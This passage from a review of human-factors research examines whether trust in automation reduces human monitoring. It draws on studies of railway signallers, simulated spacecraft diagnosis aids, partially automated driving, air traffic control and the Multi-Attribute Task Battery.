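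Some of those differences could be due to chance. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, there were 57 comparisons, and about three would come out significant even if trust were unrelated to behaviour. Balfe and colleagues found nine, seven of them for intervention, which is hard to explain by chance alone. The lack of a significant result for monitoring is only weak evidence that trust makes no difference there, because the comparison included just eight signallers in the low group and six in the high group. A comparison that small would more often than not miss a difference of one standard deviation.

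The measure of monitoring was also crude. The researcher judged it from posture and counted it only when the signaller was doing nothing else. Leaning back and watching the screens counted, although in the pilot study some signallers sat with their hands behind their heads and the researcher couldn't tell whether they were looking at the screens. Sitting up and watching one spot intently often meant the signaller was waiting for the right moment to step in. A signaller might monitor a lot because he distrusted ARS, because he had already decided to overrule it, or because there was nobody around to talk to.

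Signallers with more quiet time tended to monitor less, and they were more willing to assume that ARS was right about a decision they were unsure of. This is a slight hint that people who trust more monitor less. But these signallers differed from the others on only two of the 19 statements, and about one difference would be expected by chance.

### Complacency questionnaires

Some psychologists have looked for a tendency to monitor automation too little that a person would show across different machines. The standard questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, dates from the early 1990s. One of its questions is whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues point out that most of its questions are about trusting various machines rather than monitoring them. A study that used the scale to show that trust leads to complacency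 would therefore come close to correlating two measures of trust.

The researchers wrote ten new statements and gave them to 475 people online. Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups. One was about using automation to lighten a heavy workload, and the other was about whether automation needs watching, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". People's general tendency to trust machines correlated .56 with the first group but only .16 with the second. How glad someone is to hand work over to a machine apparently has little to do with whether they think it needs monitoring.

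Merritt and colleagues also asked how often people would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. People more inclined to trust machines said they would monitor slightly less (a correlation of −.15). Believing that monitoring is unnecessary predicted their answers better (−.38), which is not surprising because the two sets of questions are nearly the same. The old scale barely predicted them (−.08). With 475 people, the weak correlation with trust is probably real, but it is between trust in machines in general and what people imagine they would do. People who say they would watch a self-driving car constantly might still look at their phones after twenty minutes without incident.

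### Gaze as a measure of trust

Gaze is an attractive measure of trust because it doesn't require interrupting people with questions. According to Patton, researchers who use it assume that more looking means less trust. Patton also suggests that monitoring "may be the best behavioral measure of trust", and Hergeth and colleagues ran their driving study partly to test whether gaze could measure trust.

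Testing whether gaze can measure trust is reasonable here, because the researchers also asked drivers about their trust. But if later researchers rely on the result and stop asking, the link between trust and monitoring would become true by definition. Even a correlation of −.31 leaves about 90% of the variance in monitoring unexplained by reported trust. Patton describes experiments in which people with more work to do looked at the automated task less, although their trust had stayed the same or even fallen. Someone relying on gaze alone would have wrongly concluded that their trust had risen.

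Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, see this as part of a wider confusion, in which researchers often measure something related to trust and call it trust. They use a model that separates trust from the qualities people see in a machine, which come before it, and from the risks people take with the machine, which come after. Asking people directly is also difficult, because trust changes during a task, a questionnaire at the end captures only one moment, and people may not know their own attitudes very well. Kohn and colleagues also complain that newcomers to the field often write their own questions without testing them.

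Noisy measures make a relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose 70% of the variation in trust ratings reflects real differences in trust, and the same is true of the monitoring measure. A true correlation of −.40 would then show up as about −.28. The weak results are therefore compatible with a fairly substantial effect of trust. Better measurement might reveal a stronger correlation, but it would not show whether trust affects monitoring or monitoring affects trust.

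### When one person's trust changes

The loop describes what happens as a supervisor comes to trust a machine more, which comparing different supervisors may not show. For example, a conscientious officer might rate his trust in the GPS at 6 out of 10 and check it 20 times a watch, while a careless one rates his at 4 and checks it 10 times. Each could still check less often as his own trust grew, even though the officer who trusts the GPS more also checks it more.

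Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, avoided this problem by comparing drivers with themselves. Forty people sat in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was in sunshine. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the experimenters told the drivers that half their pay depended on how well it went, though everyone received the full amount. Eight times in each drive, a voice over the intercom asked how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

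| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust fell and monitoring rose, as the loop requires. Relative to how much drivers differed from one another, the change in trust was more than twice as large as the change in gaze. All the drivers did the low-risk drive first, so the order could have affected the results. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have made the fall in trust smaller, because trust normally grows with use.

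The comparison doesn't establish that the drivers looked at the road more because they trusted the car less. Heavy rain and money at stake are both good reasons to watch the road, whatever a driver thinks of the car, so the risk could have lowered trust and raised monitoring separately. Ebinger and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether the drivers whose trust fell furthest were also the ones who looked up most. They note that earlier driving studies disagree about whether trust and monitoring are correlated.

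On a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Among the drivers who experienced this early in the drive, trust dropped and monitoring rose at once. They then went back to the video about as quickly as they had looked up from it, while their trust took longer to recover. If where they looked depended only on trust, trust and monitoring should have returned to their earlier levels together. However, this comparison uses about 20 drivers and gaze averaged over whole minutes, and Ebinger and colleagues do not claim that the difference is real.

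Hergeth and colleagues also found that drivers whose trust grew during the session tended to monitor less as it went on. This fits the loop more closely, because the road and the rules stayed much the same. Boredom could still produce the same pattern, since a driver who has seen nothing happen for half an hour may both trust the car more and be tired of watching it.

### Which comes first

Monitoring may also affect trust. A supervisor who checks little only because he is busy will see fewer failures than a colleague who checks everything, as in the small model of the loop, and will probably come to trust the machine more. A researcher comparing the two would find that the one who trusts more monitors less, even if trust had no influence on monitoring. The loop depends on influence in both directions, which a correlation cannot show.

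Monitoring can also raise trust. Someone who at first doubts a reliable machine and keeps checking it will mostly find that it was right. This might explain why people in Pak's study who opened the extra information more often were also more trusting, although nobody has tested that explanation on the study's data.

To test whether trust affects monitoring, an experimenter has to change people's trust without changing the automation. Bowden and colleagues came close to this in 2021 with a simulated air traffic control task in which automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft and failed only once. They varied how reliable they told people the automation would be. People trusted it more when they expected high reliability, and they were better at detecting the failure if it happened while they expected low reliability. Since the automation was the same, the difference must have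 come from what people believed about it.

But believing that a system is reliable can reduce checking even if trust, as an attitude, plays no part. A controller who has just heard that the system rarely fails has good reason to spend the time on something else, and might do so without feeling any warmer towards it. The same belief could also explain the higher trust ratings. A better test would change how people feel about the system, perhaps by giving it a more pleasant voice, while keeping their estimates of its failure rate the same. If they then checked it less, trust itself would be the likely cause.

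## How trust and checking change with successes and failures

To observe the loop between trust and checking, researchers have to follow the same supervisors while a machine works, fails and works again. If the loop is strong, supervisors should check less the longer the machine works well, and more of them should miss a failure after a long run of good performance than after a short one.

### How far one failure moves trust

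Trust rises after successes and falls after failures, much as the loop requires. In Lee and Moray's juice plant, volunteers could run each of two pumps and a heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They did ten practice trials and fifty experimental ones over three days. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose gently while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed to respond accurately. In Lee and Moray's equation, inertia makes trust recover more slowly than it drops.

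Yang and colleagues exposed 75 people to many more failures, because two faults in fifty trials reveal little about what makes one failure worse than another. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then took 40 tests. In each test, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's advice, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After each test, participants marked their trust in the aid on a scale, which was converted to a score from 0 to 100.

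| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Good advice that led to a right answer raised trust more when the person had first been wrong and so needed the advice. Among people whose first answer was right, bad advice lowered trust more when they gave up that answer because of it than when they ignored it. If supervisors react the same way, a failure they catch before it does harm will lower their trust in the machine less than one they miss that later causes damage.

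A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Yang and colleagues call the extra weight of failures a negativity bias, but a failure of a good machine is more informative than a success. Suppose a supervisor has seen 20 cases, including one failure, and estimates the failure rate at 5%. Another success lowers that estimate to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Another failure raises it to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, which is 19 times as large a change. By the same arithmetic, a failure should count for nine successes if the machine is right 90% of the time, and for a little over two if it is right 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the size of trust adjustments, so people with the best aid may have reacted too mildly to its mistakes. The arithmetic is only a rough standard, since trust is an attitude and not an estimate of a failure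 rate.

Trust still grew, even though a failure lowered it more than a success raised it. When an aid is right nine times in ten, the nine successes add roughly 12 points and the one failure takes away about 4. After the last test, trust averaged 82 in the group whose aid was right 90% of the time and 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time.

The participants could check the aid's advice only against their own memory, and the feedback revealed every mistake the aid made. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to failures they know about, but not whether their checking would have changed with their trust.

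### Trust and checking in a simulated spacecraft

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), measured both trust and checking. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. When something broke, a red light came on and an automated aid named the cause. The student could accept the diagnosis and have the aid carry out the repair, or look at the raw data first. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs appeared only when the student clicked on them, and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded exactly what each student had opened. The students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that popped up about twice a minute.

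The operators had spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing faults by hand, and had passed a test on another day. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it.

The experiment had four groups of 22 students. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones in two groups, and after 20 correct ones, spread over four half-hour blocks, in the other two. In one group of each pair, it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The experimenters told everyone to expect five blocks so that nobody would anticipate the end of the experiment.

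Reichenbach and colleagues tracked trust over time in the two groups that worked for four blocks. Without an early failure, trust started high, rose over the first three blocks, and fell after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. With an early failure, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 successes to make up for one failure, close to the 19 calculated above for someone who expects the aid to be wrong once in 20 cases.

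Students who had met an early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for those who had not. At the end, all four groups received the wrong diagnosis, and the table shows how many students accepted it.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
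| Early failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

### Whether success wears checking down

Reichenbach and colleagues proposed two feedback loops like those in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, and concluded that both determined how much the students checked. Their data support the negative loop, driven by failures, much better than the positive one, driven by successes.

The share of needed readings that the students opened did not change significantly from block to block in either group. If success gradually reduced checking, that share should have been lower in the fourth block than in the first. Trust rose in the group without an early failure, while checking stayed about the same. In the group with an early failure, trust mostly recovered and checking stayed nearly complete.

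Among students with no early failure, the wrong diagnosis misled half as many after 20 successes as after five, which was also the opposite of the expected result.

One defense of the positive loop against these results is that the groups were small. The difference between six people and three could easily be chance, and a 95% interval for the effect of the longer run extends from 36 percentage points fewer errors to 11 points more. A large harmful effect of 15 extra successes is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one.

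The measure of checking may also have been too insensitive to show a decline. An average of 92% leaves plenty of room to fall, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why it did not. But the measure counted only the readings that were strictly necessary, and these took a few clicks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports this experiment again, alongside an earlier one that also used a second measure. In the earlier experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid for three blocks of 40 minutes. Throughout, they opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, but they opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings, a wider set that included some that were useful but not essential.

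Some checking declined as the aid kept succeeding. Manzey and colleagues see this as an improvement in technique, because the students skipped only readings they didn't need. That is a fair view of a simulator with nine possible malfunctions, but in a real plant those extra readings might reveal a fault nobody had thought of.

Students also checked somewhat less when checking took more effort. They did 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. The positive loop might have been stronger if checks had taken more than a few clicks. Clicking on a reading also doesn't guarantee taking it in, and five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed.

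The students may also have checked the diagnoses because the experimenters had just told them to cross-check every one, and people who know they are being studied tend to follow instructions. If so, the experiment shows that instructions can briefly override trust, but the loop between trust and checking might still take hold once the effect of the instructions fades.

Manzey and colleagues note that laboratory experiments compress into hours what usually develops over months and years. The students spent only two hours with the aid. But their trust rose in that time without the expected effect on checking, which weakens this defense of the loop. The defense would hold only if checking lags well behind trust, or if trust has to rise further before it affects checking.

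The experiment could test whether success alone reduces checking, but it left out the part of the loop in which unnoticed failures keep trust too high. When an operator accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair did not work and the red light stayed on, so the operator could tell that the diagnosis was wrong. The aid also made no mistakes between the first case and the last. In terms of the small model with invented numbers, every failure became apparent without a check (v = 1).

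Testing that would require a machine that occasionally fails in ways that only a check reveals. An experimenter could give two groups the same machine with the same failures, but afterwards tell only one group about every failure it had missed. If the loop exists, the uninformed group should trust the machine more and check it less as the hours pass.

### The first-failure effect

People supervising a reliable machine often handle its first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) give the usual explanation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which is that operators sometimes rely on automation too much because it has worked properly for a long time.

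The spacecraft experiment supports the effect itself. The wrong diagnosis at the end misled 20.4% of the students for whom it was the first failure and 4.5% of those for whom it was the second. Trust also fell less after a second failure than after a first. The evidence is limited because there were only 11 errors. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at just under 5%.

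The usual explanation fits less well, because the length of the run made no detectable difference. Perhaps what matters is whether people have ever seen the machine fail. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong, but only some had watched it happen. Those students had also had some practice at recognising a bad diagnosis, so they may have been more skilled as well as more careful. Skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since they also opened more of the necessary readings. Trainers can use this effect by including failures in training.

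Experiments in the same laboratory also found very different error rates after similar runs of correct diagnoses. In the earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues report, the aid's first wrong diagnosis came after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, which gives a direct measure of the monitoring gap, about 36 percentage points. In the later experiment, only 14% accepted a wrong diagnosis that came after 20 correct ones. In two other studies with the same kind of task, the figures were 21% and 75%. Other factors must therefore matter a good deal, such as how hard the particular fault was to recognise or how long people had trained.

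Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies of machines other than cars that disagree about whether an early or a late failure reduces trust more. They suggest that the studies may disagree because they measured trust differently. One asked people about their trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds. The other added up changes in trust during the session, and stopped before people who experienced a late failure had time to regain trust.

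Ebinger and colleagues compared trust ratings just before and just after a failure. In their simulated car, trust fell by an average of 31% when the car first swerved into the next lane early in the drive, and by 35% when it first did so late. The difference was not significant, but with about 20 drivers in each group, late failures could plausibly have cut trust by up to 19 percentage points more than early ones, or up to 12 points less. The early failure came in the third drive, so it was not very early, although the experimenters told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system.

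People responded differently to a failure in the two experiments. The students' trust gradually returned while their checking stayed high, whereas the drivers went back to their videos quickly, while their trust was still recovering. This may be because checking was easier for the students, who needed only a few clicks and had no other way to spot a bad diagnosis before accepting it. The drivers had to give up their videos to watch the road, and may have expected to notice another swerve anyway. Neither result fits a simple loop in which checking changes in step with trust.

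### Studies over several sessions

In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people attend three sessions. In each session, participants did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of signals that were 70% reliable. Over time, they came to trust the signals' performance more and looked at the monitoring task less. Their trust based on how the signalling system worked, or on what its designers meant it to do, did not increase.

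The loop predicts this pattern, and unlike in the spacecraft experiment, people looked less as their trust grew. But the growth in trust may not have caused the decline in looking, even though both happened over the same three sessions. People may have learned how seldom they needed to look, or found a more efficient way to share their time between the tasks. Sato and colleagues suggest that experience with the system helps people match their trust to what it can do. If so, their participants were too wary at first and corrected this, which does not require the loop.

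Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tracked trust and gaze over a longer period. Their volunteers drove the same simulated city commute five times in 9 to 13 days. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to supervise it. For 22 drivers, the car handled everything until the last drive. In a second study some months later, the car alerted another 23 drivers five times per drive that it could not handle the situation and that they needed to take over.

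In the first group, trust was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but drivers still spent around 20% of the time in every drive looking away from the road. They looked less at the instrument cluster, which showed whether the automation was on, in the fourth drive than in the first. Their glances away from the road also seemed to grow longer over the first four drives, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test that trend statistically. The glances became shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because people expected something to happen in the last session.

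The car's warnings may have prevented a larger decline. They sounded whenever a driver looked away from the middle of the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. They limited how far drivers' attention could slip as their trust grew, much as the instruction to check everything may have kept the students from checking less.

About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car failed to react to a 10 km/h sign and a barricade across its lane, and gave no warning. Drivers who had never met a limit of the system responded later:

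| | No earlier limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering the car's limits restrains drivers' trust and improves their responses. The faster reactions fit the finding that an early failure made the students more careful. The evidence on trust is less convincing because the second group already trusted the car less before the first drive, when they had not yet encountered any limits on the commute. The two groups also took part at different times of year, and drivers were not randomly assigned to them. The second group looked at the instrument cluster more, but the requests to take over appeared there.

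All the drivers met the unannounced failure in their fifth drive, so the study does not show whether they would have reacted faster in their first.

Drivers on real roads become less engaged over several weeks of using partial automation. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Disengagement From Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, 20 volunteers drove cars that could keep their speed and their distance from the car ahead and, in some cases, steer. The longer they used these systems, the more they took their hands off the wheel, used their phones or fiddled with the car's electronics. The change was clearest when the car steered. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) recount in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that, later in the month, Volvo drivers were more likely to turn to such distractions when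 the car was steering than when they drove it themselves.

The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* suggests that drivers may be extra careful when they first use partial automation. It increased their workload at first, possibly because they were watching the road more closely than in ordinary driving. After about six weeks with the car, they paid less attention to driving, at least on undemanding roads.

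These field results support the reply that two hours in a laboratory is too short. But drivers might behave the same way if they had learned which stretches of road need little attention, or had grown bored. A driver who picks up a phone may also still look up in time to notice a failure. To tell whether growing trust is responsible, researchers would need to ask the same drivers about their trust every few days and see whether those whose trust rises first are also the first to pick up their phones.

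## How competing tasks draw attention away from automation

Nearly all the supervisors described so far who missed failures had something else to do, such as the drivers watching videos and the officers plotting positions on the Royal Majesty. These other tasks might explain much of the monitoring gap, even without the effect of trust. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the usual reasoning that attention is a limited supply of mental energy, that every task draws on it, and that performance suffers when the tasks together demand more than is available.

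### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of the evidence comes from experiments using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that Comstock and Arnegard developed at NASA around 1990. Participants do several simplified cockpit tasks at once, each in its own window. In the tracking task, they use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel task, they keep two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. In the monitoring task, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers move constantly, and press a key when a pointer goes out of range. Some later versions add radio messages.

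When nobody is steering the target, it visibly drifts away within seconds. A stray pointer, however, returns to normal by itself after ten seconds and leaves no trace, so a person who was looking elsewhere never learns that anything was wrong.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) first tested how automating one of these tasks affected the others. They had 24 young adults work with one task automated at a time, for ten minutes. People responded to stray pointers faster when the computer took over tracking or fuel management, as the limited-supply view predicts, although the advantage faded with practice. They were worse at watching whatever the computer had taken over. The experimenters had built occasional oddities into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the target, and people later reported half of those in tracking, 40% of those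 in monitoring and only a quarter of those in fuel management.

### The 1993 experiment

The best-known demonstration of the monitoring gap, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), uses the same battery. People steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the automation fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault from the pointer and press the right key.

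For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions.

People who had other tasks to do detected only 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, other people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone who was looking, and almost all the misses in the first experiment were due to poor monitoring.

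These percentages give a rough idea of how often people looked at the gauges. If glances were evenly spaced and always caught any fault that was showing, someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults that last ten seconds, and someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. On those assumptions, one group looked twice a minute and the other five times. At one second per glance, the better group would have spent three more seconds a minute on the gauges.

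That may be why their vigilance didn't measurably worsen their other work. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in tracking or fuel management. People with constant automation could apparently have watched it much more closely and still done their other tasks about as well, so a shortage of time can't fully explain their misses. The other tasks seem to have made people willing to leave the gauges unchecked without forcing them to.

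### What the variable automation changed

Drawing on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, Parasuraman and colleagues expected the variable group to do better. Langer used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. People have less chance to settle into a view of automation that keeps changing. This mindset resembles trust in a machine, but it depends on how consistent the machine is rather than how good it is.

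The results fit that idea better than they fit an explanation based on reliability. Among people with constant automation, those whose system missed seven faults per block and those whose system missed only two did not differ significantly in the share of missed faults they detected. If failures lower trust and lower trust increases checking, the first group should have watched much more closely. At a detection rate of 33%, they would have noticed two or three failures every ten minutes, which is plenty of evidence that the system needed watching. However, with only about six people at each reliability level, even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

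The feedback loop might still have been at work. In the battery, unlike in the spacecraft simulator, a failure that nobody sees disappears without consequences, so the loop's first condition is met. In the small model of the loop, this is the case where v = 0 and checking can collapse. The gap between the constant and variable groups also grew over the blocks, as one would expect if inattention reinforced itself. But the 1992 report contains no trust ratings, so it can't be used to tell whether trust grew in the constant group or people just got used to looking elsewhere.

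For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to detect every fault themselves. Detection improved in the constant-automation group but stayed below that of the variable group. Both groups had been about equally good at the gauges during training, when they did everything by hand, so the difference must have come from the automation they used afterwards.

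The instructions also matter when judging how negligent the participants were. During training, the experimenters asked for equal attention to all three tasks. For the real trials, they told people to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were now automated, but added that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervising. A person who looked at the gauges twice a minute could have argued that they were roughly following instructions. Everyone received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why variable automation led to better detection, but they may help explain why detection under constant automation was as low as 33%.

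### Moving the gauges and making failures rarer

In the original layout, the manual tasks were in the middle of the display and the gauges were at the edge, so people might have missed failures because of where the gauges were. Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by moving the automated gauges to the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks. Six had automation that was always 87.5% reliable, and for the other six its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. People again monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied, and the group that monitored better again did no worse on the other tasks. Moving the gauges didn't solve the problem, though twelve people are too few to show whether it helped a little.

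A more serious objection is that the automation failed far too often. Even the better version missed two faults every ten minutes, which no airline would tolerate. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had people monitor automation for a single failure. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, cite this study as evidence that people supervising highly reliable systems detect fewer of their misses. They also report that when Bailey and Scerbo set reliability at 87%, 98% and 99.7% in a simulated aircraft, people detected fewer failures as reliability rose. This effect persisted over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

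So the gap doesn't depend on unrealistically bad automation, and may be wider with good automation. But the automation may not cause all of that widening, because people find rare signals harder to detect even without a computer's help.

### When watching is the only job

A few years before the 1993 experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked for complacency and largely failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs. The experimenters warned them that the aid would probably miss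 a few and that they were its backup. The aid missed two pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to search less and less as the session went on, and so to miss more of these pairs than students working alone. The table shows the results.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs detected, of 40 | 35 | 36 |
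| Average time to detect the early pair | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to detect the late pair | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The aid barely changed how many pairs the students found. The experiment had too few events to rule out a drop in detection of up to 16 percentage points, but even a drop that large would be far smaller than the difference between the groups in 1993.

The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to notice the first pair that the aid missed, after only a handful of correct alerts. This resembles the first-failure effect, but it appeared much too early to have been caused by a long run of success. By the end of the session the difference had nearly gone, but only because the unaided students had slowed down, probably because two hours of searching had tired them. Boredom and tiredness rose about equally in both groups.

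Two features of the task made the students' job easier than it looks, so this result does not show that automation is harmless when people have nothing else to do. First, each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, nine times as long as a stray pointer in the battery. Someone who checked every 30 seconds would miss two-thirds of the battery's faults but would have three chances to find each pair. Second, the students also had to notice when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and the computer did not help with that. Searching for the Xs meant reading the same numbers that would reveal a missed pair, so the aided students had a reason to keep looking at them however much they relied on the aid. They found all of the Xs, and did so as quickly as the other group.

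The second experiment in the 1993 paper supports the same conclusion more strongly, because it used the battery's own gauges and gave people no other task that would keep them looking at those gauges.

### Air traffic controllers

Professionals, like students, can fail to monitor automation closely. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers were more likely to detect a conflict when they worked without the aid than when it failed to warn them. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than when they faced the same conflict without the aid.

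Poor detection went with less looking, a link that the battery studies had left to inference. This held even for controllers, whose job is largely to watch radar. The eye movements don't show why the controllers looked less. They may have trusted the aid, or they may have used the time to catch up on other work.

### Less looking without more trust

People may look away from a machine because they trust it or because they are busy. Experimenters can separate these explanations by increasing the workload without changing the automation. If trust is the cause, the extra work should have little effect on how much people look at the machine unless it also raises their trust. If busyness is the cause, they should look less regardless of any change in trust.

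In 2018, Karpinsky and colleagues made the tracking task in a task battery harder. Sato recounts that people then looked less often at the automated monitoring task and also trusted the automation less. Zhang and Yang found in 2017 that people looked less under a heavier load, while their trust stayed the same. Trust did not rise in either experiment, so a rise in trust cannot explain why people looked less.

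Karpinsky's result also doesn't fit the next step in the loop, where people who look less should see fewer failures and so come to trust the machine more. These people trusted it less. Sato's explanation is that people who gave the system less attention perceived its behaviour less accurately, and so trusted it less. People struggling to keep a target centred may also not like a system that still needs supervision, or a hard task may lower their ratings of everything.

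Sato suspected that the harder tracking task had changed people's priorities as well as their workload, because someone who finds a task difficult may decide that it is the important one and neglect the others. Sato therefore varied priority and difficulty separately. Some people were told to put tracking first and others to do as well as possible on all three tasks, and everyone received feedback on their tracking. People who gave the tasks equal priority reported less trust in the automation's performance, and Sato concluded that priority changes the effect of workload.

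People told to put tracking first lost less trust in the automation than people who gave the gauges equal priority, which suggests that neglecting a machine is not enough to lower trust in it. One possible reason is that the equal-priority group saw more of the automation's mistakes. That would be the loop's mechanism, in which looking more lowers trust. It would also mean that load and priority affect trust in different ways, and that trust fell in Karpinsky's experiment more because of the strain of a harder task than because people looked away.

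People can neglect a task simply because another has priority, even when the neglected task has no automation to trust. *When automation fails* (Stasch and Mack, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people monitored the task battery's gauges by hand while the tracking task was fully automated, automated but failing half the time, or manual. The experimenters told them to put tracking first in stormy weather and to treat all the tasks equally in good weather, and scored them on how well their eye movements followed those instructions. When tracking came first, people detected 13% fewer gauge faults and took slightly longer over the ones they did detect. They detected about 9% more faults when reliable automation did the tracking than when they did it by hand.

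These effects are small compared with the 49-point difference in the 1993 experiment. Stasch and Mack's participants knew that nothing else was monitoring the gauges. The two studies suggest that other work causes some neglect of any task, and that people neglect a task much more when they think a computer is handling it. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in many other ways.

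### Supervising several machines

People who supervise several automated systems at once have to choose which to watch. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of 96 people as they monitored displays with automation that was 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, although they should have spent most of their time on the system they trusted least if trust governed where they looked. They detected a similar share of failures at each level of reliability, and did worse when their workload was high.

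Foroughi and colleagues interpret this equal looking as system-wide trust, meaning that people form one opinion of the whole set of machines rather than a separate opinion of each. That is reasonable, but people may instead have noticed the difference in reliability and kept to a fixed scanning routine anyway, perhaps because a routine is easier to follow under pressure. Either way, differences in trust between the displays had little influence on where people looked. Equal looking was a mistake only if another division of attention would have been better.

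People also overlooked about two and a half times as many of the automation's misses as its false alarms. A false alarm produces an alert, but people find a miss only if they are already looking. Extra work therefore most impairs the detection of silent failures, which the human in the loop is relied on to catch.

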